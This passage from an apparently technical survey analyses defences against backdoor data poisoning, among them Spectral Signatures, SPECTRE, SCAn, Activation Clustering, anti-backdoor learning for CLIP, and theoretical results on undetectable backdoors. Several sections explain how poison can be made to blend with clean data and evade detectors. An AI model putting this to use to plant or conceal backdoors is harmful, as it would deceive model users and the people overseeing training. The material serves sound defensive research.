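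With a shift of only 2, the variance is $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 4 = 1.19$. If the clean points also vary along a second axis with variance 3, much as photographs of bananas range from close-ups to market stalls, that axis becomes the top direction. The poisoned points have no unusual position on it, so a defender who removes the seven or eight highest scorers will usually catch none of them. At this poison rate, the shift would have to exceed about 6.5 for its axis to have a larger variance than the second one.

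Tran and colleagues prove that the method works when

$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is below one half and $\sigma^2$ is now an upper limit on the variance of both groups in every direction. Under this condition, there is a cut-off that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples exceed and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples fall below. (A version for finite samples replaces the 6 with 10 and needs more examples as the number of dimensions grows.)

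The condition requires a shift of about 11 for the 100 points with variance 1 in every direction. The shift of 10 falls just short, but the method still finds the poison easily. The condition is stricter than necessary here because the proof assumes nothing about the shape of either group. Including the natural axis with variance 3 raises the required shift to 19.

Rarer poison has to lie farther from the clean examples to meet the condition. At a poison rate of 1% within the class and a variance of 1, the condition requires a shift of about 24.5. An attacker who needs fewer poisoned examples therefore leaves a fainter signature. The method also has trouble when half the class is poisoned, because the average then lies midway between the two groups and both get the same scores.

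### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with small marks, such as a single coloured pixel. When they labelled marked cars as cats, the largest singular value for the cat class rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. Across their tests with 250 poisoned images, the method left at most 57 in the class and often none. The trigger then fooled the retrained network at most 1.5 percentage points more often than it fooled an unpoisoned one. They also merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class to increase the natural variation within the class, and the method still removed every poisoned car.

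Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that Spectral Signatures worked over a much narrower range. They labelled trucks with a single-pixel trigger as deer and varied the number of poisoned images. The defence removed 471 of 500, 103 of 250 and none of 125. Those 125 images were enough for an ASR of 63%, which rose to 83% after the defence deleted only clean images and the model was retrained. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the rise may be chance.

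Detection of label-consistent poisoning fell just as sharply. In two of the three variants that Hayase and colleagues tried, Spectral Signatures found all 250 poisoned images when there were 250, but at most one when there were 125. The success at 250 supports the idea that a signature can arise without a difference in class. The drop at 125 fits the variance formula, in which halving the poison rate roughly halves the poison's contribution and can bring it below the natural variation.

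Researchers still use the method. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process source code. Every attack tested in that paper could reach an ASR of 100%, even at a poison rate of 1%.

### SPECTRE: measuring the shift against clean variation

Hayase and colleagues trace the failures to poison that shifts the class along a direction in which clean examples vary little. In the earlier example with a shift of 2, if the clean and poisoned points each have a variance of only 0.04 along that axis (a standard deviation of 0.2), the poisoned points are ten standard deviations from the clean ones. The variance of the whole class along the axis is still only $0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23$, so Spectral Signatures again picks the natural axis with variance 3.

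SPECTRE corrects for this by whitening, which divides the coordinates along each axis by the standard deviation of the clean examples along it. The variance along the natural axis falls from 3 to 1. The shift grows from 2 to 10, and the variance along its axis becomes $0.23/0.04 = 5.75$, as in the first example. In general, whitening multiplies the centred representations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the clean examples. This matrix describes how much the examples vary along each axis and how their coordinates vary together.

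Whitening helps much less when the two groups overlap. If the clean variance along the shifted axis is 1, whitening still makes that axis the top direction, with a variance of 1.19 against 1 along the others. But removing the eight highest-scoring points along it would catch only two or three of the five poisoned points. With 100 points, chance variation could also hide such a small difference in variance.

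A defender without trusted clean data can't calculate the clean covariance directly. The covariance of the whole class is a poor substitute, because whitening with it sets the variance to 1 along every axis, including the shifted one. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, designed to recover the clean covariance from contaminated data. The estimator looks for a quadratic combination of the coordinates that varies more than it would under a normal distribution, discards the examples most responsible and repeats the process until it finds no such combination. In a test with 250 images poisoned with a faint wave pattern, SPECTRE's scoring found 2 without whitening, 105 with ordinary whitening and 248 with robust whitening.

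The robust estimator has a mathematical guarantee, but only if the clean examples follow a normal distribution and there are enough of them. The number needed grows roughly with $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class, and the representations had 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE first reduces the number of dimensions sharply. Even with 20 dimensions and 5% poison, $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ is 160,000. The guarantee therefore probably doesn't cover the experiments, and the evidence for SPECTRE is mainly experimental.

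No fixed number of dimensions worked in every case. Keeping too few discarded the direction that separated the poison, while keeping too many included directions in which the clean data were far from normally distributed, which made the estimator fail. SPECTRE tries a range of numbers, re-estimates the clean covariance without the suspected examples for each, and keeps the number that gives the highest average outlier score. In the worst case, this method removed 87% of the poison, compared with 0% for a fixed 20 dimensions and 4% for a fixed 100.

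The outlier score itself combines several directions. Let $z_{ij}$ be the position of example $i$ along the $j$-th principal axis after whitening, and let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the whole class along that axis. The score is

$$\tau_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j z_{ij}^2}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j=\exp\left(4\,\frac{\lambda_j-1}{\lambda_{\max}-1}\right).$$

The most stretched axis has a weight of $e^4 \approx 55$, compared with 1 for an axis with the normal variance of 1. In one test with 500 poisoned images, the weighted score removed all of them, while using only the top direction missed 118 because the poison had stretched the class in several directions at once.

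The defender must give SPECTRE the fraction of the class that is poisoned. The estimator uses this fraction, and SPECTRE again removes 1.5 times the number of examples it implies, but only from the class it identifies as the target. Hayase and colleagues found that removing somewhat more or fewer examples made little difference once the number removed exceeded the true number of poisoned examples. This is weaker evidence about what happens when the estimator itself receives a wrong fraction. SPECTRE identified the right class in every test where the undefended ASR exceeded 33%, but it selects only one class, so a defender facing several target labels would have to adapt it.

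In an additional test against an attack that weakened the spectral signature, SPECTRE removed at most one of 125 poisoned images for three of the nine label pairs. For dogs labelled as cats, the retrained network still had an ASR of 67%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the clean and poisoned representations had already merged in an earlier layer.

*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves that filtering prevents a backdoor in a simplified setting, where a defence uses SPECTRE to exclude malicious participants when several parties train a network together. A good estimate of the clean covariance would not be enough on its own to prove this.

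### SCAn: one group or two?

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead estimate the clean variation from trusted clean data. They developed their method, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn), after showing that an attack could defeat Activation Clustering by making the trigger less dominant in the representation.

SCAn treats each representation as a sum, $r=\mu_t+e$, where $\mu_t$ is common to everything in class $t$ and $e$ is variation such as lighting or pose. It assumes that this variation has the same distribution in every class, as when different people's faces turn and smile in much the same ways. The defender can therefore estimate a single covariance matrix $S$ from clean examples of all classes and use it to examine a suspect class.

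For each class, SCAn compares two descriptions of the representations: one normal distribution with centre $\mu$, or two with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, all with covariance $S$. It splits the class at random, estimates the two centres, reassigns the examples and repeats until the groups stop changing. This resembles 2-means, except that SCAn measures distances relative to the clean variation. Writing $g(i)$ for the group of example $i$, the test statistic is

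$$J=\sum_i\left[(r_i-\mu)^{\top}S^{-1}(r_i-\mu)-(r_i-\mu_{g(i)})^{\top}S^{-1}(r_i-\mu_{g(i)})\right].$$

$J$ is the total reduction in squared distance from using two centres instead of one. For the example with 95 clean points, 5 poisoned points, a variance of 1 and a shift of 10, the correct split gives $J = 100 \times 4.75 = 475$. Splitting 100 clean, normally distributed points with variance 1 at their mean still gives about 64. With a shift of 2, the correct split gives only 19, so SCAn would also struggle to detect poison this close to the clean points.

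SCAn therefore compares the classes with one another. It flags a class if its $J$ differs from the median by more than about 7.4 times the typical deviation. This works only if most classes are clean. On a set of German road signs with 43 classes, SCAn with a clean set of 1% of the data began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. With a clean set of 18%, it could handle 21 poisoned classes.

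The main experiments used 10% of each dataset as clean data, but Tang and colleagues found that 0.3% was enough to distinguish a single target class from the others. SCAn also still worked when up to 17% of the images in each class of the supposedly clean set were poisoned.

The assumption of shared variation seems more natural for faces and road signs than for bananas and churches, though SCAn also detected the poisoned class on ImageNet. In a large set of face photographs, classes with both baby and adult pictures of the same person scored higher than other clean classes, but well below the poisoned ones. A class with stronger natural subgroups could be harder to distinguish from a poisoned class.

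### What the defender has to know

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) groups Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn together because all four depend on latent separability. They also all need class labels, but their other requirements differ.

| Method | Poison rate | Trusted clean data | What must be in the minority |
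|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | a limit, for the size test only | none | poison within the class, for the size and silhouette tests |
| Spectral Signatures | upper bound | none | poison within the class |
| SPECTRE | estimate | none | poison within the class |
| SCAn | not needed | 0.3% to 18% of the data in the tests | poisoned classes |

A defender who knows little about the attacker may find a small clean set easier to obtain than a reliable poison rate. If 500 examples are poisoned but the defender's bound is 100, Spectral Signatures removes only 150 examples from the target class and leaves at least 350 poisoned ones. Neither Spectral Signatures nor SPECTRE, as described, checks whether an attack took place, so both remove examples even from an unpoisoned dataset. SCAn can identify a class as unpoisoned, as can Activation Clustering with exclusionary reclassification.

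SCAn should also work better on heavily poisoned classes. For a correct split, $J$ is proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is largest when half the class is poisoned. At that rate, Tamang's version of Activation Clustering flagged nothing, and Spectral Signatures scores can't separate the two groups.

Knowing the target class and the poison rate helps little if the representations of poisoned and clean images hardly differ. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures against an attack that left little separation between them. The defender knew which class was poisoned and removed 135 of its 800 images, but for most label pairs this removed none of the 100 poisoned images.

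## When poisoned and clean examples do not separate

A detector that relies on latent separability can miss the poison even when poisoned and clean examples do separate, for example because the poisoned group is too small to detect. Qi and colleagues ran Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE on the same poisoned datasets and also measured how well the poison had separated. This measurement helps to show whether a detector failed because the examples did not separate or because the detector itself was weak.

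### Six published attacks

The main test used CIFAR-10, a small network called ResNet-20, and 150 poisoned images, which made up 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. Three of the six attacks were versions of BadNet, Blended and label-consistent poisoning. Of the others, ISSBA adds faint noise that differs from image to image, Dynamic computes a separate pattern for each image, and TaCT plants a trigger that works only on images from one chosen class. The last four columns show the share of poisoned images each detector removed, averaged over three runs.

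| Attack | ASR, no defence | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9% | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blended | 89.0% | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 0% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Label-consistent | 93.6% | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 100% |

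SPECTRE removed nearly all the poisoned images every time and only 0.2% of the clean ones. However, Qi and colleagues helped it by basing the number of images it removed on the true number of poisoned ones. They also trained networks with and without random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops, and reported whichever result was better for the defence. A real defender would not know which to choose, so all the figures in the table are upper bounds on how well the defences perform.

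The three figures near one third for Activation Clustering probably mean that it found almost all the poison in one run and none in the other two. The success rates after retraining fit this reading. For TaCT the average was 65.2%, close to the average of two runs at the undefended rate and one near zero.

Removing most of the poisoned images doesn't always remove the backdoor. Spectral Signatures removed about 63% of the poisoned images for both ISSBA and TaCT. After retraining, the attack success rate was 1.1% for ISSBA but 96.4% for TaCT.

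### How a two-way split misses a small group

Activation Clustering removed no images, poisoned or clean, under the Blended and ISSBA attacks. The version that Qi and colleagues tested removes a cluster only if it contains less than 35% of its class, so the algorithm must have split the target class into two clusters that each contained at least 35% of the images.

The poisoned images had nevertheless separated from the clean ones. Qi and colleagues calculated silhouette scores using the true division into poisoned and clean images, which a defender would not have, and got 0.26 for Blended, 0.39 for ISSBA and 0.47 for BadNet. ISSBA scored almost the same as label-consistent poisoning, which Activation Clustering detected at least some of the time.

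A low poison rate can explain how 2-means misses a group that is really there. Take a class of 100 examples with a variance of 1 in every direction, and let the poisoned examples lie 4 units from the clean ones. If 15 examples are poisoned, separating them reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centres, which 2-means minimises, by

$$100 \times 0.15 \times 0.85 \times 4^2 = 204.$$

Cutting the class in half along an unrelated direction reduces it by only about 64, so 2-means finds the poison. With 3 poisoned examples, separating them reduces the total by only

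$$100 \times 0.03 \times 0.97 \times 4^2 \approx 47,$$

and cutting the class in half is the better split. Each cluster then holds about half the class, so a size limit of 35% raises no alarm.

More generally, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, the clean examples are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$ and the two groups are a distance $\Delta$ apart, 2-means prefers the correct split when

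$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2 > \frac{2}{\pi}\sigma^2.$$

The distance has to exceed about 2.2 standard deviations at a poison rate of 15%, 4.7 at 3% and 8 at 1%, so the condition is much easier to meet at the higher rates that Chen and colleagues originally tested.

Exclusionary reclassification, the test that Chen and colleagues recommended, would probably not have helped here. A cluster with more than 35% of the class contains at least 1,800 images, and at most 150 of them are poisoned. A second network, trained without the cluster, should assign most of these images to their own label, so the cluster would pass as clean.

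Qi and colleagues doubled the poison to 300 images for five of the attacks. Activation Clustering then found 95.7% of the Dynamic poison and 85.3% of the Blended poison, though for Blended it also discarded 16.1% of the clean images. It still found none of the ISSBA poison. The calculation above doesn't explain why, since ISSBA had separated more clearly than Blended at 150 images. Spectral Signatures removed 63.5% of the ISSBA poison at 150 images but only 19.3% at 300. Averages over three runs can vary a good deal, but the ISSBA results suggest that other factors matter besides poison rate and distance.

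### The ranking changes with the dataset

SPECTRE did much better than Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10, but worse on German road signs. With 0.3% of the training set poisoned, SPECTRE removed none of the poison for Blended, Dynamic or TaCT, although all three backdoors had attack success rates above 86%. Spectral Signatures removed between 70.9% and 97.5% of the same poison, but also 17.8% of the clean images. SPECTRE cleans only one of the 43 classes, so it may have removed no poison because it selected the wrong one, but Qi and colleagues do not say whether it did.

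On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, SPECTRE again removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks, while Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none. One of the attacks used a visible patch on 1% of the training set, or about 9% of the target class. Tamang's later test poisoned CIFAR-10 at the same rate, and there Activation Clustering found most of the poison.

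Results can differ even on the same dataset. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compared several defences on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-9 network and simple triggers such as a small black square. It measured accuracy on triggered images, so higher is better for the defender. In one test, with wrongly labelled poison in 1.5% of the training set, accuracy was 19.9% without a defence, 19.7% after Activation Clustering, 20.2% after SPECTRE and still only 31.0% after Spectral Signatures.

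These figures seem to conflict with Qi and colleagues' test, in which every BadNet image was removed even though the poisoning rate was one-fifth as high. The two groups used different networks and triggers, and neither paper resolves the conflict. Both groups also stood to gain if existing detectors did poorly, because Qi and colleagues were proposing an attack and Khaddaj and colleagues a rival defence. A defender can't safely assume that a detector's score on one combination of network, trigger and dataset will hold for another.

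### Poison designed to mix in

The attackers discussed so far made no special effort to hide the poison from these detectors. An attacker who controls only the training data can design poison that mixes with the clean examples in representation space. In Qi and colleagues' main test, SPECTRE removed at most 7% of such poison, and the retrained networks still had attack success rates of 69.0% and 94.8% for the two versions tested.

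The disguise worked less well with 1,000 poisoned images than with 150. The detectors found much more of the poison, presumably because the extra examples trained the network to respond more strongly to the trigger. Even with 150, Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between the poisoned and clean groups when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to look for the best boundary. So a backdoor can succeed without latent separability, but the attacker has to give something up to achieve this.

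### Backdoors that nobody planted

Even a network trained on clean data can respond to a fixed pattern as a backdoored one does. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) call such weaknesses natural backdoors. They looked for them in 56 normally trained models they had downloaded, 40 of which classified images.

Their method starts with a trigger of a certain form, such as a patch, and adjusts it until the model gives the target label for as many images as possible. A penalty keeps the trigger no larger than the corresponding trigger in a published attack. In one ImageNet model, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the image, produced the target label for 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. Some language models were equally vulnerable. Adding the single word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed one sentiment classifier's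 output on 90% of them.

Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model they examined. Three existing scanners, which check trained models for hidden triggers, found 24, 53 and 65 of them. The scanners found only patch triggers, but Tao and colleagues also searched for many other kinds.

For the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the average ASR varied with the form of the trigger:

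| Form of trigger | Average ASR of natural backdoors |
|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95% |
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | 86.4% |
| Smooth warp (WaNet) | 31.5% |

The top row is weak evidence about the models because a picture that is half aeroplane arguably is a picture of an aeroplane, and Tao and colleagues did not find the result surprising. The patches are better evidence because a person would still recognise the original object. Warps were the only form that Tao and colleagues concluded does not occur naturally.

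One study traced most natural backdoors to the training data. Triggers built to fool three CIFAR-10 models usually also worked on models with other architectures, mostly with attack success rates above 70%. The models had been trained on the same images, so they had probably learned some of the same superficial features. Architecture matters too, since most triggers transferred better within a family of networks than outside it. Changing training settings such as the batch size weakened some triggers, but they still worked about half the time.

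Tao and colleagues also tested whether the silhouette score from Activation Clustering could expose natural backdoors. For each of several classes, they compared a set of clean validation images with a set that also contained triggered ones. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggered images. This task differs from cleaning training data, where a natural backdoor leaves no poisoned examples to find, but the result shows that triggered inputs do not always stand out in a network's representations. A natural trigger uses features the network learned from ordinary images, which is probably why triggered inputs resemble ordinary members of the target class.

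An input filter called STRIP had similar trouble. It overlays other images on a suspect input and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, since a planted trigger tends to dominate whatever else is in the picture. Against natural patches that worked on every class, STRIP missed at least 20% of the triggered inputs on 17 of 20 ImageNet models.

Retraining was more successful, and it doesn't depend on whether anybody planted the weakness. Tao and colleagues repeatedly generated natural patches for a CIFAR-10 model and trained the model to ignore them. The attack success rate of new patches fell from 95.0% to 26.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers that gave the whole picture the colours of a sunrise still worked 73.3% of the time, so a defender would have to train against each broad kind of trigger.

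The origin of a backdoor still matters to the attacker. An attacker who exploits a natural backdoor needs access to the trained model and has to accept whatever trigger the search finds. Someone who poisons the training data can choose the trigger in advance and use it without seeing the model's weights.

### Why detection needs an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nothing in the data distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network tended to classify pictures from other classes as cats if they contained a hat. The training images were fairly realistic and their labels were correct, so it isn't clear what a detector should have flagged.

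Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to change the training data. An ordinary ImageNet classifier can label a picture "tennis ball" when somebody adds a small tennis ball to it, and earlier work found that adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". The birthday-cake pictures in CC3M are another case of a trigger that no attacker planted.

Suppose two datasets contain exactly the same images and labels, including many cats wearing hats. An attacker added the hats in one dataset, while in the other the cats were wearing them when photographed. A detector that uses only the data must classify both datasets the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. To distinguish them, it must assume something about what clean data or attacks look like. Robust statistics makes such assumptions explicit, for example that clean data follow something close to a normal distribution, but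 nobody has a comparable description of clean photographs.

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumptions they make, and each assumption suggests a way for the defence to fail.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in representation space | the poison mixes with the clean examples |
| The trigger has a limited size or a particular form | the trigger is large but looks natural, like a hat |
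| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones | the poisoned images have correct labels |
| Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | accuracy also depends on rare features |

The last assumption supports defences with guaranteed results. A defender trains many networks on different parts of the data and lets them vote, so a few poisoned examples can affect only a few votes. If the defender also wants good accuracy, the guarantees cover only small amounts of poison.

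The argument rules out a detector that works on every dataset and against every trigger, but detection is still possible in some cases. For example, ordinary photographs of cats don't have a fixed square of noise in the corner, so a detector can reasonably treat such a square as suspicious.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues base their own defence on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears or a red square. Its strength is how much one more training example with that feature affects the model.

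To define this, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with the feature $\phi$ when the training set contains exactly $k$ other examples with that feature. The output is the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. The strength is then

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

A model's output on a rare dog breed can improve noticeably with one more picture of that breed, but adding another picture with grass in it changes very little.

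There is a sensible reason to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature. If another feature were stronger, it would make an even better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to remove the trigger first. Khaddaj and colleagues also point out that an effective trigger must be strong at some stage. A model does badly on the poisoned examples when trained without any of them and well when trained with all of them, so its output on them must rise at some point as more are added.

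That reasoning doesn't establish where the output rises, which turned out to matter. The defence measures strength by training on random subsets of the data, usually half of it. In a test with 5% of the training set poisoned, half the poison was enough to plant the backdoor fully, so adding more had no effect and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The strength scores separated poisoned from clean examples only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of 60.9%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect). With subsets of 30%, the AUROC rose to 99.3%. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a defender wouldn't know that and might have to try several subset sizes.

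The detection itself has three steps:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data.
2. Estimate from them how much each training example raises or lowers the output on every other example.
3. Search for a group of examples that strongly support one another, and remove the examples that appear in such groups most often.

The defence worked in all eight test settings. It removed at least 10% of the training set each time. After retraining, accuracy on triggered images was between 83.1% and 85.1%, and clean accuracy was 1.6 to 3.3 points lower than without the defence.

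An older method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better than the new defence in six of the eight settings. It relies on the third assumption in the table, that poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones. It did worse in the other two settings, both with correctly labelled poison, where that assumption is least likely to hold. In one of them, its accuracy on triggered images was only 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the new defence.

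The new defence also requires a huge amount of computation, since Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each setting. That is possible with a small network and CIFAR-10, but not with a model the size of CLIP. The method finds a strong feature whether or not an attacker put it there, so it would still remove 10% of the images from an unpoisoned dataset.

### What cryptography rules out

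Some backdoors are undetectable in a much stricter sense. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays someone else to train a classifier. The attacker fully controls the training, returns a model that behaves normally, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

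"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor from the client who receives the model. If the client can only query the model, then for any classifier, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. For two simple types of model, the client can't detect the backdoor even with the complete model, the training data and the random numbers used in training. These types are networks with one hidden layer and random Fourier feature models, which apply a linear classifier to randomly chosen waves.

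The stronger result shows that no efficient test can detect the backdoor in those models. This includes tests of their representations, because the client could calculate those from the weights. Cleaning the training data doesn't help either, since the attacker has not poisoned it. The proof doesn't cover the deep networks in the experiments above, or an attacker who can only alter some of the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues leave other training methods as an open question.

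Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a defender can remove a backdoor from a model without detecting it, if the model meets a certain smoothness condition. Their method is similar to an existing defence that averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input, so that a small alteration to the input has little effect.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender may also have an easier task if the suspect input is available. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with a game between an attacker and a defender:

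1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function $f$ from a known class of functions with yes-or-no outputs, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

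The defender sees the complete function but doesn't know whether it is the original. The trigger must be random, because if the attacker could choose it, either function could be the "original" and the other its altered version, and the defender could not tell which was which. The two identical datasets of cats in hats pose much the same problem.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible probability of winning is

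$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for proportionality up to a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender wins by relearning the function from a limited number of examples. The defender labels random inputs with the function they were given, uses these examples to predict the output for the suspect input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output, the defender rejects the input. Each sample must be large enough for good predictions but small enough that it rarely includes an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ.

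Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. The proof then uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an altered answer, and the majority vote makes this harmless. The defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so for a large network the result is useful only if the backdoor affects an extremely small share of inputs.

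Limiting the defender's computing time changes which classes of functions can be defended. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, an efficient defence exists by the same strategy. But if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can represent any reasonably fast computation. A defender with unlimited time could still win that game, so the evidence of the backdoor is present in the circuit but takes too much computation to extract. A large enough neural network can imitate such a circuit, so no efficient defence can work for all networks, though one might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

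Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. A decision tree checks bits of the input one at a time until it reaches an answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, each check halves the share of inputs that continue along a given path, so an answer that very few inputs reach must come after many checks. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one random input in a million goes through 30 or more checks. The defender can therefore count the checks and reject the input if there are too many, which takes no longer than using the tree once. Christiano and colleagues have not found an equally natural class of functions that has an efficient defence but no efficient learning algorithm.

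None of these theorems establishes how well a detector can do against ordinary data poisoning, where the attacker chooses the trigger but not the weights. The game doesn't let the attacker choose the trigger, and both sets of impossibility results require that the attacker choose the weights. In experiments, attackers who control training have made poisoned and clean representations indistinguishable. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could do the same by poisoning data alone.

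## Poisoned pairs: cleaning image–caption data before and during training

Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn all start by sorting the training data by class, but image–caption pairs have no classes. A picture captioned "banana bread cooling on the kitchen table" could belong with bananas, bread or kitchens. To collect every caption about the attacker's target, a defender would first have to guess the target.

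Treating the whole dataset as one class doesn't help, because the poison is then too rare. Bansal and colleagues planted a working backdoor with 75 pairs, 0.0025% of the data. At that rate, the earlier calculation for 2-means implies that the poisoned group would have to lie about 160 standard deviations from the clean examples before the algorithm separated it, compared with 4.7 at a rate of 3%. The calculation assumes that embeddings are normally distributed. Those of web images aren't, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. A defence for CLIP therefore has to judge each pair individually or by its nearest neighbours.

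### What Anti-Backdoor Learning left behind

Bansal and colleagues adapted Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a defence for ordinary classifiers, to CLIP. ABL assumes that a network learns a trigger faster than ordinary features, so it flags the training examples with the lowest loss and then trains the network to unlearn them. Bansal and colleagues tested it on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs of each kind.

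| Poisoning | Poisoned pairs found | Poisoned pairs missed | ASR, no defence | ASR with ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 64.66% | about 530 | 99.94% | 99.89% |
| Blended | 54.26% | about 686 | 99.45% | 99.41% |
| Label-consistent | 3 pairs | 1,497 | 83.58% | 88.20% |

ABL found almost two thirds of the BadNet poison, but the 530 pairs it missed are seven times the 75 that gave an ASR of 95.26% in the same study. It would have had to find 95% of the poison just to get down to 75. This share rises as the attacker plants more pairs, reaching 99.5% with 15,000.

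Huang and colleagues also ran ABL on CLIP, ranking pairs by their average loss over the first ten epochs. For the patch trigger, the AUROC was 27.9%, which is the chance that a random poisoned pair ranks as more suspicious than a random clean one. The poisoned pairs therefore tended to have higher losses than the clean ones, the opposite of what ABL assumes. Huang and colleagues point out that a pair's loss in contrastive training is noisy because it depends on which other pairs are in the batch. Noise could explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one this far below it.

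### When the caption fits the picture

A model can fit a picture of a dog to a banana caption only by learning the trigger or by memorising the pair. In label-consistent poisoning, the picture does show a banana, so the model can match it to its caption whether or not it learns the trigger, and the loss can fall just as it does for any other banana pair. Bansal and colleagues give this as the reason ABL found only 3 of the 1,500 poisoned pairs. Flagging 0.2% of the dataset at random would have found about as many.

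A more direct filter would discard pairs whose picture and caption do not match. It would also miss label-consistent poison, and it struggles even with wrong captions unless the defender already has a clean CLIP model to measure the match. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, tested the filter without a clean model, using a million pairs from CC3M and poison aimed at particular pictures, with no trigger. After one epoch of training on this data, they set a similarity cut-off that would discard 75% of the poison, which they could do only because they knew which pairs were poisoned.

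| Poison rate | Clean pairs discarded |
|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% |

At the two higher rates, much of the poison already looked like well-matched data after a single epoch. At the lowest rate, Yang and colleagues trained a model on the remaining data, and it still gave the attacker's answer for more than half of the targeted pictures.

### Missed poison costs more than lost pairs

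Recall is the share of poisoned pairs that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned. If 300 of three million pairs are poisoned, a detector that discards 30,000 pairs, including all 300, has 100% recall but 1% precision. It still leaves the defender with 99% of the data and no backdoor. A more cautious detector might flag 200 pairs, all of them poisoned. Its precision is 100%, but it leaves 100 poisoned pairs in the data, which may well be enough to create a backdoor.

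This reasoning assumes that the lost pairs contribute little to training, which seems true for CC3M. Huang and colleagues used the detector described below to discard 10% of the dataset, then trained new models on the rest. Across eight kinds of poisoning and seven image benchmarks, average zero-shot accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Classifiers trained on the embeddings lost about 0.8 points on average, and 3.1 in the worst case.

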